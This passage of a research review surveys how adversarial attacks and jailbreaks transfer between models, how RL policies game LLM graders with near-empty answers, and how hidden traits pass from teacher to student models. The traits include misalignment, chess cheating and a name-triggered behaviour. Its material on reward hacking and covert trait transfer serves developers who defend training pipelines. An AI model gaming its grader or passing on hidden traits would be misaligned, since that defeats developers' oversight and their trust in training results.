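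In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) offered a geometric explanation of why an image altered to fool one model can also fool another. An image can be changed in a huge number of directions, and they found that the misleading changes form a connected region with many dimensions rather than being isolated. The larger these regions are, the more likely two models' regions are to overlap, and the overlap they measured was substantial. They also found that different models' boundaries between categories were close to each other. But transfer is not inevitable, as they gave examples in which it did not occur.

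In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attributed the overlap to what models learn from their data. Images contain faint patterns that people don't notice but that help predict the right category. To show this, they trained a network on images that looked to a person like one category but carried the faint patterns of another, and were labeled as the second. Nearly all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the network then classified many ordinary images correctly. Models trained on similar data tend to pick up the same patterns, so an attack that manipulates those patterns works on many of them.

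If so, changing only the initial weights or the architecture would give limited protection, as it does against ordinary errors. Even a separate set of images would help little if it came from the same source.

Transfer between current language models depends on how similarly they represent text internally. In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025), Angell, Brinkmann and He tested 33 jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safety training, on 20 open models. A jailbreak was more likely to transfer if it worked strongly on the first model and if the two models represented harmless prompts in similar ways. Transfer also increased when the researchers made models more similar by distilling one from another using only harmless data. Ghanem also lists transferable attacks as a consequence of shared lineage.

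In other settings, attacks rarely transfer. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) studied more than 40 models that accept both images and text, in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*. Images made to jailbreak one model, or several at once, worked on those models but rarely on any others, even when the models shared an image-processing component or a language model. Transfer partly succeeded only between nearly identical models, such as two checkpoints from the same training run.

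Some attacks may rely on meaning and others on the details of one network, which would reconcile these findings. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks written in natural language, such as those that give the model a persona, transferred far more often than those written in a cipher. The reward gaming that persisted with mixed panels looks more like the natural-language attacks, because any model trained on human text interprets long answers, lists and confident assurances in much the same way.

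Graders from different model families can share a weakness but differ greatly in how strongly they show it. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that graders from various families could accept nearly empty answers, even when they had the correct answer for comparison. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven graders on 14 kinds of empty or meaningless answers. One grader accepted two of these kinds on more than 60% of problems, while another accepted none of them on more than 0.4%.

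### Can ensembles be trained to have different weaknesses?

If similar models share weaknesses by default, a developer could try to train them to have different ones. Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) did this with image classifiers in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*. They rewarded the networks in an ensemble for assigning different probabilities to the wrong categories. They reported that attacks that fooled one network fooled the others less often, and that the ensemble resisted attacks better.

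In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) retested 13 published defences, including this ensemble, and defeated them all. The ensemble's original tests had used attacks that stopped searching too early. Making the networks' predictions differ on ordinary images had not removed the inputs that misled all of them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses: Ensembles of Weak Defenses are not Strong*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) had similarly defeated combinations of defences with attacks designed for the whole combination.

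*DVERGE* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) later targeted the weaknesses more directly by training each network to avoid the faint patterns that made the others vulnerable. Such ensembles resisted attacks transferred from outside models better than earlier ensembles did. But low transfer between members is not enough to protect a training pipeline. Reinforcement learning against a panel acts on the combined score, so it resembles an attack on the whole ensemble. If an output fools one member but the others reject it, the search continues until it finds an output that fools enough of them.

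### How much do attacks reveal about accidental gaming?

A deliberate attack that fools several graders is good evidence that they share a weakness, but weaker evidence that a model will find it during training. An attacker can look inside a model and aim for a particular mistake, whereas a model in training has to produce the misleading output by chance before the grader can reward it.

Lyu and colleagues measured how much this matters. For each kind of meaningless answer, they multiplied the rate at which the model produced it before training by the rate at which the grader accepted it. With 256 answers in each training step, this gives the expected number of false rewards per step:

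exposure = 256 × production rate × acceptance rate.

A model exploited its grader in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first kind of answer to take hold was the one with the highest exposure, but in only 6 was it also the one the grader accepted most often. A test that measures only what fools a grader would therefore have picked the wrong weakness in half of those runs.

Accuracy on ordinary answers was also a poor guide to how easily a grader could be fooled. One grader was a fine-tuned version of another. It was more accurate than the original (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted one meaningless answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original. On hard problems, models learned to exploit the fine-tuned grader in all three runs and the original in one. Fine-tuning can therefore turn a grader's mild weakness into a serious one.

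Lyu and colleagues tested one grader at a time, but the same calculation suggests when a second would help. Suppose a model gives a particular meaningless answer 2% of the time, and a grader accepts it on 60% of problems. The developer then adds a second grader with the same acceptance rate and rewards only answers that both accept. The table shows the exposure in each case. In the main runs, no kind of answer with an exposure below 1.9 took hold.

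| Graders | Share of problems on which all accept | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| One grader | 60% | 3.1 |
| Two that accept it on the same problems | 60% | 3.1 |
| Two that accept it independently | 36% | 1.8 |
| One of them plus a grader that accepts it on 0.4% of problems | At most 0.4% | At most 0.02 |

The second grader is useless if it has the same weakness on the same problems, and it helps most if it hardly has the weakness at all. The threshold of 1.9 applies only to this set-up, and a longer run might exploit answers with lower exposure.

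These experiments also made gaming more likely than usual. The original model gave any of the 14 kinds of meaningless answer in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of such answers to its fine-tuning data. Without these examples, no exploitation occurred within 300 training steps. Exploitation also occurred only on hard problems, where a false reward is often the only reward in its group and so has a larger effect on training.

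Blocking one weakness may not be enough. In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one kind of meaningless answer, and in every run the model learned to exploit another kind. In three of the four runs, their exposure scores correctly predicted which kind it would be. A developer who adds a grader because it rejects a known trick should also check whether it rejects the other tricks that the existing graders accept.

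## How do hidden traits pass from a teacher model to a student?

When a teacher and a student share a base model, training the student to imitate the teacher on any subject tends to move the student's weights in the direction the teacher's weights moved. This can give the student a trait that is never mentioned in the training data. A theorem shows why the weights move this way in the first small step of training. Researchers still disagree about how traits pass between large language models, including whether the transfer depends on a form of fine-tuning that uses less compute.

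### The experiment with number sequences

The main evidence comes from the owl experiment mentioned earlier and similar ones by Cloud and colleagues, who published them in *Nature* in 2026. A typical one had five steps:

1. They gave the teacher a trait, either by fine-tuning it or by telling it in its system prompt (standing instructions that come before a conversation) that it loved owls.
2. They asked the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
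3. They threw out every answer that was not a plain list in the required format.
4. They fine-tuned the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
5. They asked the student to name its favourite animal, in many different wordings.

Students trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite more than 60% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). The rate was 12% for students whose teacher had no favourite, so training on numbers alone does not explain the increase. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger effect in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The model chose cats in 3.1% of its answers before training, 2.9% after training on an ordinary teacher's numbers, and 91.1% after training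 on numbers from a teacher that favoured cats.

Cloud and colleagues also found transfer when the teacher wrote computer code. In another test, a misaligned teacher, one that tended to give harmful answers, generated lists of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. The same happened when the teacher solved mathematics problems and the student was trained on its reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. The researchers kept only traces that were correct and harmless. Students of the misaligned teacher still gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, while students of ordinary teachers did not. This result is especially relevant to developers, who often train models on other models' reasoning.

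How strongly a trait passes to the student depends partly on the subject of the training data. When Li and colleagues had the cat-loving teacher answer medical questions instead of continuing number lists, the student chose cats 34.3% of the time, much less than with numbers but still about ten times the original rate. In the earlier example about medicines, model A's flattery might therefore pass to model C less strongly than through random numbers.

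Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested traits more complex than a favourite animal in larger Qwen models. One teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Students trained on this teacher's number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Another teacher answered in French only if the prompt contained a woman's name. Its student did so for 23.5% of prompts with women's names and for none with men's names, so it had partly learned the trigger as well as the behaviour. In both cases, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities, but a skill also passed through ordinary text. When a teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests, training on those answers raised a student's letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%.

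The student's trait may differ from the teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that students often pick up related traits, sometimes more strongly than the teacher's own trait. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that most experiments use teachers that like something, such as owls, so they can't show whether the student learns to like owls or just becomes more likely to mention them. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's known flaw could therefore miss a related one.

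### Why imitation moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem about this, and its simplest form takes only a few lines. Let θ₀ be the weights that teacher and student both start from, and f(θ) the outputs of a model with weights θ on the training prompts. Fine-tuning gives the teacher its trait by shifting its weights by a small amount Δ. The Jacobian J is a table of how much each output changes when each weight increases slightly from θ₀. For a small shift, the teacher's outputs are approximately

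f(θ₀ + Δ) ≈ f(θ₀) + JΔ.

The student's outputs are still f(θ₀), so the gap between the two models is JΔ. To reduce the square of this gap, gradient descent (the standard training method) changes each weight in proportion to how much that weight helps to close it. This amounts to multiplying the gap by Jᵀ, which is J with its rows and columns swapped. If η is the step size, the student's first step is

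step = η JᵀJΔ.

The inner product of this step with Δ is positive if the two point in broadly the same direction and negative if they point in opposite directions. It equals

Δ · step = η ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖².

This is a squared length multiplied by a positive number, so it is never negative, whatever the prompts are about. It is zero only if, at this level of approximation, the teacher's shift has no effect on its outputs to these prompts. If the teacher got its trait from a small step of gradient descent, Δ points in the direction that strengthens the trait fastest, so a student that moves partly in that direction strengthens it too. Language models are trained with a different measure of the gap, which gives some outputs more weight but doesn't change the sign of the result.

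For example, a model might have just two weights, a and b. Its liking for owls is a, and the next number it writes is a + b. Fine-tuning raises the teacher's a by 1, so its numbers also rise by 1. The student is trained only on the numbers and could match them by raising a, b or both. Gradient descent raises each by a half, so the student gains half of the teacher's new liking for owls.

The argument uses the shared start in two places. The gap is JΔ only because the two models gave identical outputs before the teacher changed. The result is a square only because the same J describes both the teacher's change and the student's correction. If the student has different starting weights, with outputs g and Jacobian K, its first step is proportional to

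Kᵀ(f(θ₀) − g + JΔ).

The term f(θ₀) − g is the difference between the two base models, which is unrelated to the trait and may be much larger than JΔ. Without this term, the inner product with Δ would be (KΔ) · (JΔ), which can still be positive, negative or zero. If the models have different numbers of weights, the inner product isn't defined. In the small example, a student whose liking for owls is a − b could match the same numbers by raising both weights equally, which would leave its liking for owls unchanged. The theorem therefore neither predicts nor rules out transfer to a student that starts from a different base model.

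### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers one small step, but real training takes thousands. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, checked the later steps in a small network that recognises handwritten digits, using a set-up from Cloud and colleagues. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits. The student starts from the same weights and learns only to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student still recognised 55% of digits on average, compared with the 10% expected from guessing.

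On about 78% of training steps, the update that improved the student's imitation also slightly improved its digit recognition. The directions for improving imitation and digit recognition were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075 (1 would mean identical directions), but the small overlap accumulated over many steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed this overlap from each update, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but recognised only 10% of digits. This is strong evidence for the theorem's mechanism in small networks. Li and colleagues confirmed that the shared start matters in a similar network, where a student with different initial weights did no better than guessing.

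Even with a shared start, a trait may barely transfer, because the part of Δ that carries it may barely affect the outputs the student copies. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained ordinary and quantum networks to recognise both digits and clothing, then taught the teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same weights as the teacher and copied only its digit outputs. Small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. In a simpler ordinary network, the student's rate of confusion was about 41% of the teacher's. In separate tests, they also found that transfer first grew as the teacher moved further from the shared start, then weakened when it moved too far for the approximation to hold.

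The theorem also doesn't explain the experiments in which a system prompt makes the teacher favor owls. This teacher has the same weights as the original model, so Δ is zero. The prompt changes only its activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. Explaining how the trait passes to the student requires studying both the teacher's output and its activations.

### A few tokens carry most of the signal

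In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026) looked for the signal in the training data by comparing the tokens that teachers with different favourite animals would produce at each position in the same number lists. The tokens usually matched, but they differed at about 5% to 18% of positions. They call the tokens at those positions divergence tokens.

They then trained students on only part of each list. Students trained only on the divergence tokens still acquired the trait, while training on all the other tokens produced little or no transfer. They used the extra teachers only to locate the divergence tokens and trained no student on those teachers' outputs.

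These experiments also rule out some simpler explanations. Transfer does not depend on fixed links between numbers and animals, where raising the probability of "owl" also raises the probability of a number such as 087. Shuffling the numbers disrupted transfer, and removing the linked numbers did not prevent it. It also does not depend on a large sample of text gradually revealing the teacher's exact probabilities. Transfer still occurred when the teacher always wrote its most likely token, which reveals much less about those probabilities.

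Masking divergence tokens would be hard to use as a safeguard against an unknown trait. To find the tokens, a developer has to compare teachers with different versions of the trait, which requires knowing roughly what to look for. Rewording the prompts is easier, and Schrodi and colleagues found that it usually suppressed transfer. Their work shows where the signal is but doesn't fully explain how learning a few unusual digits makes a student like owls.

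### The student learns a direction

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation based on steering vectors. A steering vector is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it talk about cats. They argue that a system prompt about loving cats has nearly the same effect as adding such a vector. To predict the numbers the teacher generates, the student learns to shift its own activations in a similar direction, which also changes its answers about animals.

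They measured the teacher's vector as the average difference in activations with and without the trait prompt. The student's vector was the average difference in activations before and after training. During training the student's shift became closely aligned with the teacher's vector, while students of ordinary teachers showed little alignment. Four tests then checked whether these vectors cause the transfer:

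| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the teacher's vector to a model without the trait prompt, then train a student on its numbers | The student acquires the trait |
| Remove the vector from a teacher that has the trait prompt, then train a student on its numbers | Almost no transfer |
| Add the student's vector to the original model, with no training | The model shows the trait |
| Undo the student's change along its own vector after training | More than half of the trait disappears |

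This account also helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Of the 16 animals Blank and colleagues tried, the ones students learned to prefer were mostly those whose vector could make the original model prefer them. For four animals, including giraffes and frogs, the vector had no such effect, and the students didn't learn the preference either. Students also learned random vectors from teachers steered with them, but acquired no recognisable trait. So a student seems to copy whatever direction shaped the data, and a trait appears only if that direction corresponds to a trait in the student.

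Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute part of this. In their tests on a Gemma and a Llama model, students of teachers with a steering vector imitated the vector, but students of teachers with a system prompt did not. Some of the disagreement may come from measurement, because Hadley and Gultepe built their reference vectors from requests to talk about an animal, whereas Blank and colleagues used the number prompts themselves. But Hadley and Gultepe also froze the model's weights and trained only a single vector on the prompted teacher's numbers. The trait still did not transfer reliably, and that result is harder to attribute to the choice of reference vector.

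A single vector probably approximates simple preferences well and skills less well. The best steering vector that Dubiński and colleagues found raised letter-counting accuracy to 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the student. On counts higher than any in the vector's training data, accuracy was 0% with the vector and 11.1% for the student. Blank and colleagues also say that their vectors do not account for the whole effect.

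Hadley and Gultepe instead emphasise accidental connections in the weights, such as a meaningless link between owls and certain digits. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as the starting point for both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Gemma and 1.3 times stronger in Llama, whereas noise should have weakened it if meaningful associations carried the trait. They tried only one way of adding noise, so the result suggests that accidental connections matter but does not show that they explain all of the transfer.

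### Does the effect depend on how the student is trained?

Many developers fine-tune with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on called an adapter. The adapter's rank determines how complicated a change it can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer in Qwen2.5-7B was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained the teacher's favourite animal.

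| Animal | Original model | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 1.8 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 21.4 | 0.9 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 46.3 | 10.3 |

This may be because a larger adapter can learn the teacher's number patterns directly, while a smaller one has to rely on a shortcut that also changes the preference. Blank and colleagues likewise found that animal preferences did not transfer in three models when they trained all the weights.

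Calling the effect an artifact of LoRA is probably too strong. When Blank and colleagues used steering vectors to give teachers more pronounced traits, such as talking like a pirate, the traits also passed to students when all the weights were trained, though less strongly than with LoRA. Transfer also occurred in the digit-recognition experiment, which trained all the network's weights. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so nobody outside the company knows whether Cloud and colleagues' strongest results depended on adapters. Training all the weights may reduce the risk, but the evidence is too limited to rely on it.

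The two teams disagree more directly about the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in the weights. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one step size for every weight, while adaptive optimizers such as Adam adjust it for each weight. Blank and colleagues found that Adam transferred the trait and SGD did not, even when both fitted the training data equally well. They traced this to a small number of adapter weights with very large gradients, which dominate SGD's updates and mask the teacher's weak signal. Nief and colleagues found similar transfer with SGD and with AdamW, a variant of Adam, but Blank and colleagues could not reproduce that result using the other team's settings. Most developers train language models with adaptive optimizers, so resolving this disagreement would do more to explain the effect than to help developers avoid it.

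Small details of the set-up can make the effect appear or vanish. Nief and colleagues saw almost no transfer in Llama 3.1 8B, while Hadley and Gultepe brought the same model close to a 100% preference for some animals. The system prompt matters too. At rank 32, the wolf student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. A student that doesn't show the trait in one test may therefore show it in another.

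### What the accounts predict for a different base model

The theorem gives no prediction for a student with a different base model, and divergence tokens don't support a firm one either. Such a student can learn to write the same unusual digits, but there is no obvious reason this should make it prefer the same animal.

The steering-vector account predicts that number sequences will transfer little or nothing between different models. Blank and colleagues reason that adding a vector changes a model's text in two ways. Some changes have a meaning that any model could learn, such as more mentions of cats, and filtering removes most of these. The rest, such as a slight preference for certain digits, depend on how the model represents cats. Another model represents cats differently, so a direction it learns from the digits is unlikely to mean "cat". Hadley and Gultepe's account predicts the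 same, because models with different starting weights should have different accidental connections. But if training on similar text gave two models some of the same connections, a trait could still pass between them.

This reasoning applies only when filtering has removed everything meaningful about the trait, which is much easier with lists of numbers than with ordinary writing. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) mentions recent evidence of transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts cover many subjects. The steering-vector account is consistent with this if some recognisable effects of the trait survive the filter.

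## Does a different base model stop the transfer of hidden traits?

A different base model stops most of the transfer of hidden traits when the student learns from text with no meaningful connection to the trait, such as lists of numbers. It protects much less when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities, or when the text contains hints of the trait that any model could pick up. Most of the experiments used simple preferences, such as a favourite animal, so it is less clear how far the results apply to traits such as flattery or dishonesty.

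### Experiments that found no transfer

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer from GPT-4.1 nano to Qwen2.5 in their number experiments. Even among the GPT models, all made by OpenAI, traits passed reliably only between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share a checkpoint. The researchers tested each pair of models in at least five runs, each with a different animal, which is enough to detect a large effect but could miss a small one.

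Blank and colleagues tested transfer between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B in both directions. The table shows how often the student named the teacher's favourite animal before and after training on the teacher's numbers.

| Teacher and student | Cat | Dog | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo teacher, Qwen student | 2.0% → 1.2% | 10.1% → 5.2% | 8.4% → 2.6% |
| Qwen teacher, OLMo student | 1.5% → 1.7% | 11.9% → 13.2% | 11.3% → 6.2% |

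When teacher and student were both Qwen2.5-7B, the rate for cats rose from 2.0% to 67.7%. Blank and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5 models of four other sizes on the same teacher's numbers, and the rates for those models changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. Models of different sizes in the same family can therefore be different enough to block nearly all of the transfer.

Two versions of one model are not different enough to stop the transfer. OLMo-3-7B comes in a chat version and a version for long reasoning. Each version got better at predicting numbers that the other had written under the influence of a trait when its own steering vector for that trait was added. The test failed between model families, where OLMo's vectors made Qwen's numbers harder to predict.

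These null results rule out strong transfer, but they could hide weak transfer. Blank and colleagues compared each student with the same model before training. Three of the six rates in the table fell by roughly half or more, so training on numbers may by itself make a model less likely to name these animals. That drop could mask a small push towards the teacher's favourite. The questions also asked for one-word answers, and only the animal's name counted. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that such questions can miss most of the transfer. Many of their students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal, but mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for something else, such as a short story.

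### Changing one difference at a time

Tang and colleagues searched much harder for weak effects, and they separated the ways two base models can differ. They used small Pythia models (160 and 410 million parameters) and OLMo models (about a billion), none of which had been trained as assistants. They fine-tuned each teacher to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with one particular animal. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of these lists. To measure the student's preference, they averaged the probability it gave to the animal's name as the next word across 50 similar sentences.

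Tang and colleagues tried ten teachers and between 30 and 56 student training settings for most pairs of base models, for a total of more than 70,000 students. For every training setting, they trained a control student on numbers from the original model, which had no added preference. Transfer might occur only with certain settings, and an average over all of them could hide it, so they counted exceedances. An exceedance is a student that gives the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control student for that animal and that pair of base models.

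Suppose the control students for one pair give "dog" a probability of at most 2%. A student counts as an exceedance only if its probability is above 2%, so a student at 1.9% doesn't count even if the control with the same settings was at only 0.5%. Tang and colleagues then measured the size of the effect by comparing each exceeding student with the control that had the same settings. If that control was at 0.5%, a student at 2.5% has a gain of 2 percentage points.

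Some students will beat every control by luck. To find out how many, Tang and colleagues took each group of students with the same settings, randomly chose one to treat as the control, and recounted the exceedances. They did this 20,000 times. The chance level in the table is the 95th percentile of the resulting shares.

| What differed between teacher and student | Students above every control | Chance level | Median gain among them (points) | Top 5% of them gained at least (points) |
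|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia: nothing | 97% | 4% | 35.3 | 86.1 |
| Pythia: data order | 47% | 3% | 6.0 | 34.9 |
| Pythia: initialization | 16% | 4% | 1.9 | 8.0 |
| Pythia: initialization and data order | 19% | 2% | 0.8 | 9.4 |
| Pythia: size | 18% | 4% | 1.9 | 12.2 |
| OLMo: nothing | 86% | 6% | 9.6 | 30.2 |
| OLMo: corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.1 | 5.5 |
| OLMo: initialization | 48% | 6% | 3.4 | 8.1 |
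| OLMo: initialization and corpus | 37% | 5% | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| Pythia and OLMo: architecture, size and corpus | 14% | 4% | 2.5 | 7.6 |

In every row, the real students produced more exceedances than any of the 20,000 random trials, so no single property that teacher and student might share is necessary for transfer. The increase was also specific to the teacher's animal. Only two cases of transfer between different models were large enough to check, and in both, the probability of "dog" rose by 3 to 4 points, while no other animal's probability rose by more than 0.1 points.

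But the table also shows that a different base model helps. With a different initialization and data order, only 19% of the Pythia students beat every control, and half of those gained less than a percentage point. The median gains describe only the students that beat every control, so they overstate the typical effect. Before training, the small Pythia models gave these animals probabilities of about 0.1% to 1.2%, so a gain of 0.8 points can more than double a preference but still leaves the animal an unlikely answer.

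The size of the effect varies greatly by animal. The row for Pythia models with a different initialization and data order combines results for dogs, cats, lions and pigs. The median gain was 0.4 points for pigs and 5.6 for dogs, and one student in the dog group gained 61 points. A developer who switches base models can expect a much smaller effect on average, but it may still be large in some cases.

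It is also unclear whether one kind of difference between base models always protects best. In Pythia, transfer was significantly stronger when the teacher and student differed only in data order than when they had different initial weights. In OLMo, sharing initial weights made no detectable difference when the two models were trained on different corpora.

Even repeating a pretraining run can produce a model different enough to affect transfer. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia-160M from the same initial weights, on the same text in the same order, but on different hardware. Transfer between the copy and the original was only about as strong as between models trained on the text in different orders. Tiny numerical differences probably accumulated over the 143,000 training steps.

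### Why did the earlier experiments find nothing?

Part of the answer is that Tang and colleagues looked for rare successes across many settings. An effect of one or two points in a fifth of the runs would be very hard to detect in a test with a few runs and one recipe. Feng and colleagues also found weak transfer between base models, and they note that Schrodi and colleagues did too.

How the student is trained can also make a large difference to transfer, at least when teacher and student share a base model. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that loved cats. A student named cats 3% of the time when they trained all its weights and 87% of the time when they trained a rank-1 LoRA adapter. Once they chose the best learning rate for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose, which corrects the earlier finding by Nief and colleagues that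 intermediate ranks transfer most. More distinct examples also strengthened transfer, but repeating a small set did not have the same effect. If transfer between different base models responds in the same way, a null result with 10,000 examples is little evidence that transfer won't occur in a pipeline that uses millions.

Transfer also depends on how long the student trains. The standard recipe of Blank and colleagues makes two passes over the data, while Tang and colleagues made up to 20. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, transfer usually peaked after 3 to 10 passes and then declined. When they were different Pythia models, it was still rising on average after 20. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came from students trained for so long that they became worse at predicting ordinary text, and a developer would normally stop sooner. But transfer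 was detectable much earlier, and the OLMo students showed it with hardly any decline in text prediction.

Longer training rarely reversed the advantage of a shared base model. Tang and colleagues made 72 comparisons in Pythia that kept the teacher and its numbers the same and changed only the student's base model. In 70 of them, the student that shared the teacher's base model had the stronger preference at every measurement. Both exceptions had the same teacher, a retrained Pythia model. Students built on that model eventually lost most of the preference they had gained, while students built on two other models kept gaining it.

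The small models may also pass on a cruder signal than chat assistants do. In one test, Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that appeared just as often, which destroyed any pattern in their order. Training a student with the same base model on these numbers still produced 40% to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In larger chat models, just shuffling the teacher's numbers disrupted transfer.

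Fine-tuning had also changed these teachers in obvious ways. The original Pythia-160M wrote lists of about 13 numbers, while the typical teacher that preferred dogs stopped after about two. A different base model might therefore block more of the transfer between modern assistants than it did here. Testing that would require an equally thorough search on chat models.

### The teacher's probabilities cross more easily

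All the results so far come from hard-label distillation, where the student sees only the teacher's text. Soft-label distillation can pass on much more. Dubiński and colleagues demonstrated this with a skill the student could not already have had. They taught a Qwen model to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, then had it continue lists of words and answer unrelated requests. A student from the same base model trained on the teacher's 32 most likely tokens at each position, after a filter had removed digits and words related to the task. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A student trained only on the teacher's text learned to answer in the right format, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

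Tang and colleagues tested whether soft labels also carry a trait to a different base model. They fine-tuned teachers on about 8,000 synthetic documents that mentioned in passing how much people love bears or another animal. The student then continued the openings of ordinary documents, and training moved its probabilities for every token towards the teacher's. The researchers excluded any continuation that mentioned an animal. Developers use a very similar setup, for example in the last stage of training Nemotron 3 Ultra.

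An experiment with ten versions of Pythia-160M tested all 100 combinations of teacher and student for bears and for lions, and a smaller set for four other animals. Every student gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than its control did. The effect was not consistently stronger when the student and teacher shared a base model.

They then tested models of different sizes and families. The preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, meaning that the student's average gain was at least 2 percentage points and clearly above zero. In the other four pairs, a teacher with at least a billion parameters taught the small Pythia-160M. In 13 of the 30 pairs, the student gained more from the different model than from a teacher with its own base model. This advantage was about 30 percentage points when AMD's version of OLMo taught two of the Pythia models. Only four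 of the 30 pairs combined models from different developers, but the preference transferred in all four.

The two experiments give the student different information, so this result need not contradict the results with numbers. A teacher with a preference for bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability in many places where neither model ends up writing it. After fine-tuning, words related to bears were among the teacher's ten most likely next tokens more than a hundred times as often as before. Filtering the text does not remove these probabilities. Since both models use "bear" with the same meaning, the student can learn from these probabilities without sharing the teacher's weights.

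Tang and colleagues checked this by removing 43 animal names from the training signal, using a version of the method that keeps only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position. Transfer then fell sharply even when teacher and student had the same base model, though some of it remained. Almost no transfer remained from Pythia-160M to Pythia-410M. So a different base model may still block the hidden part of the signal, but not the part carried by the probabilities of words that name the trait. The test covered only one preference and one pair of model sizes. A developer also has to work out what the trait is before removing the relevant words.

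Training repeatedly on a few hundred distinct documents produced about 90% as much transfer as training on 20,000. Limiting the variety of the training text is therefore unlikely to help prevent transfer.

The need for matching tokens makes some mixed pairs safer. Tang and colleagues chose pairs that divide text in mostly the same way and ignored the tokens that didn't match. Models from different vendors often divide text differently, so a developer is more likely to train on the other model's text alone. The hard-label results are the better guide in that case.

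### Some models teach traits better than they learn them

A hidden trait can transfer strongly from model A to model B but weakly from B to A. Tang and colleagues found large differences between the two directions, even for models of the same size and design. One of their retrained Pythia models passed a preference for dogs strongly to the original Pythia-160M and to another retrained copy, but picked up little from either. Among three OLMo models trained on different corpora, one was a comparatively strong teacher for both of the others, and another was a comparatively strong student of both. The pattern also depended on the trait. For cats, lions and pigs, other combinations of Pythia models gave the strongest transfer, and the differences between directions were much smaller.

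To study this more closely, they used checkpoints from different stages of the same pretraining run as teachers and students. If a checkpoint's strength as a teacher is a, and another's strength as a student is b, then the student's gain is roughly

transfer ≈ a × b.

This product accounted for 85% to 97% of the variation between pairs of Pythia checkpoints. For example, suppose checkpoint 1 has a teaching strength of 6 and a learning strength of 1, while checkpoint 2 has 2 and 5. A student built on checkpoint 2 would gain 30 points (6 × 5) from a teacher built on checkpoint 1, but a student built on checkpoint 1 would gain only 2 points (2 × 1) from a teacher built on checkpoint 2. The formula describes checkpoints of one model, so it is only a possible explanation for differences between separate models.

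In the soft-label experiments, Pythia models also became able to pass on a preference earlier in pretraining than they became able to pick one up. After only 2,000 steps, they could already pass a preference to later checkpoints, but they picked up almost nothing themselves, even from later teachers with stronger preferences.

The relative size of two models does not reliably predict how well a trait transfers between them. Developers usually distil a large model into a smaller one, and they cannot assume that transfer is weaker in that direction. With soft labels, Pythia-160M passed its preference to larger Pythia models about as well as to a copy of itself, but picked up little of their preferences in return. Among Pythia models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters, however, neither direction was clearly stronger. With lists of numbers, the average gain in preference between Pythia-160M and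 Pythia-410M was about the same in both directions.

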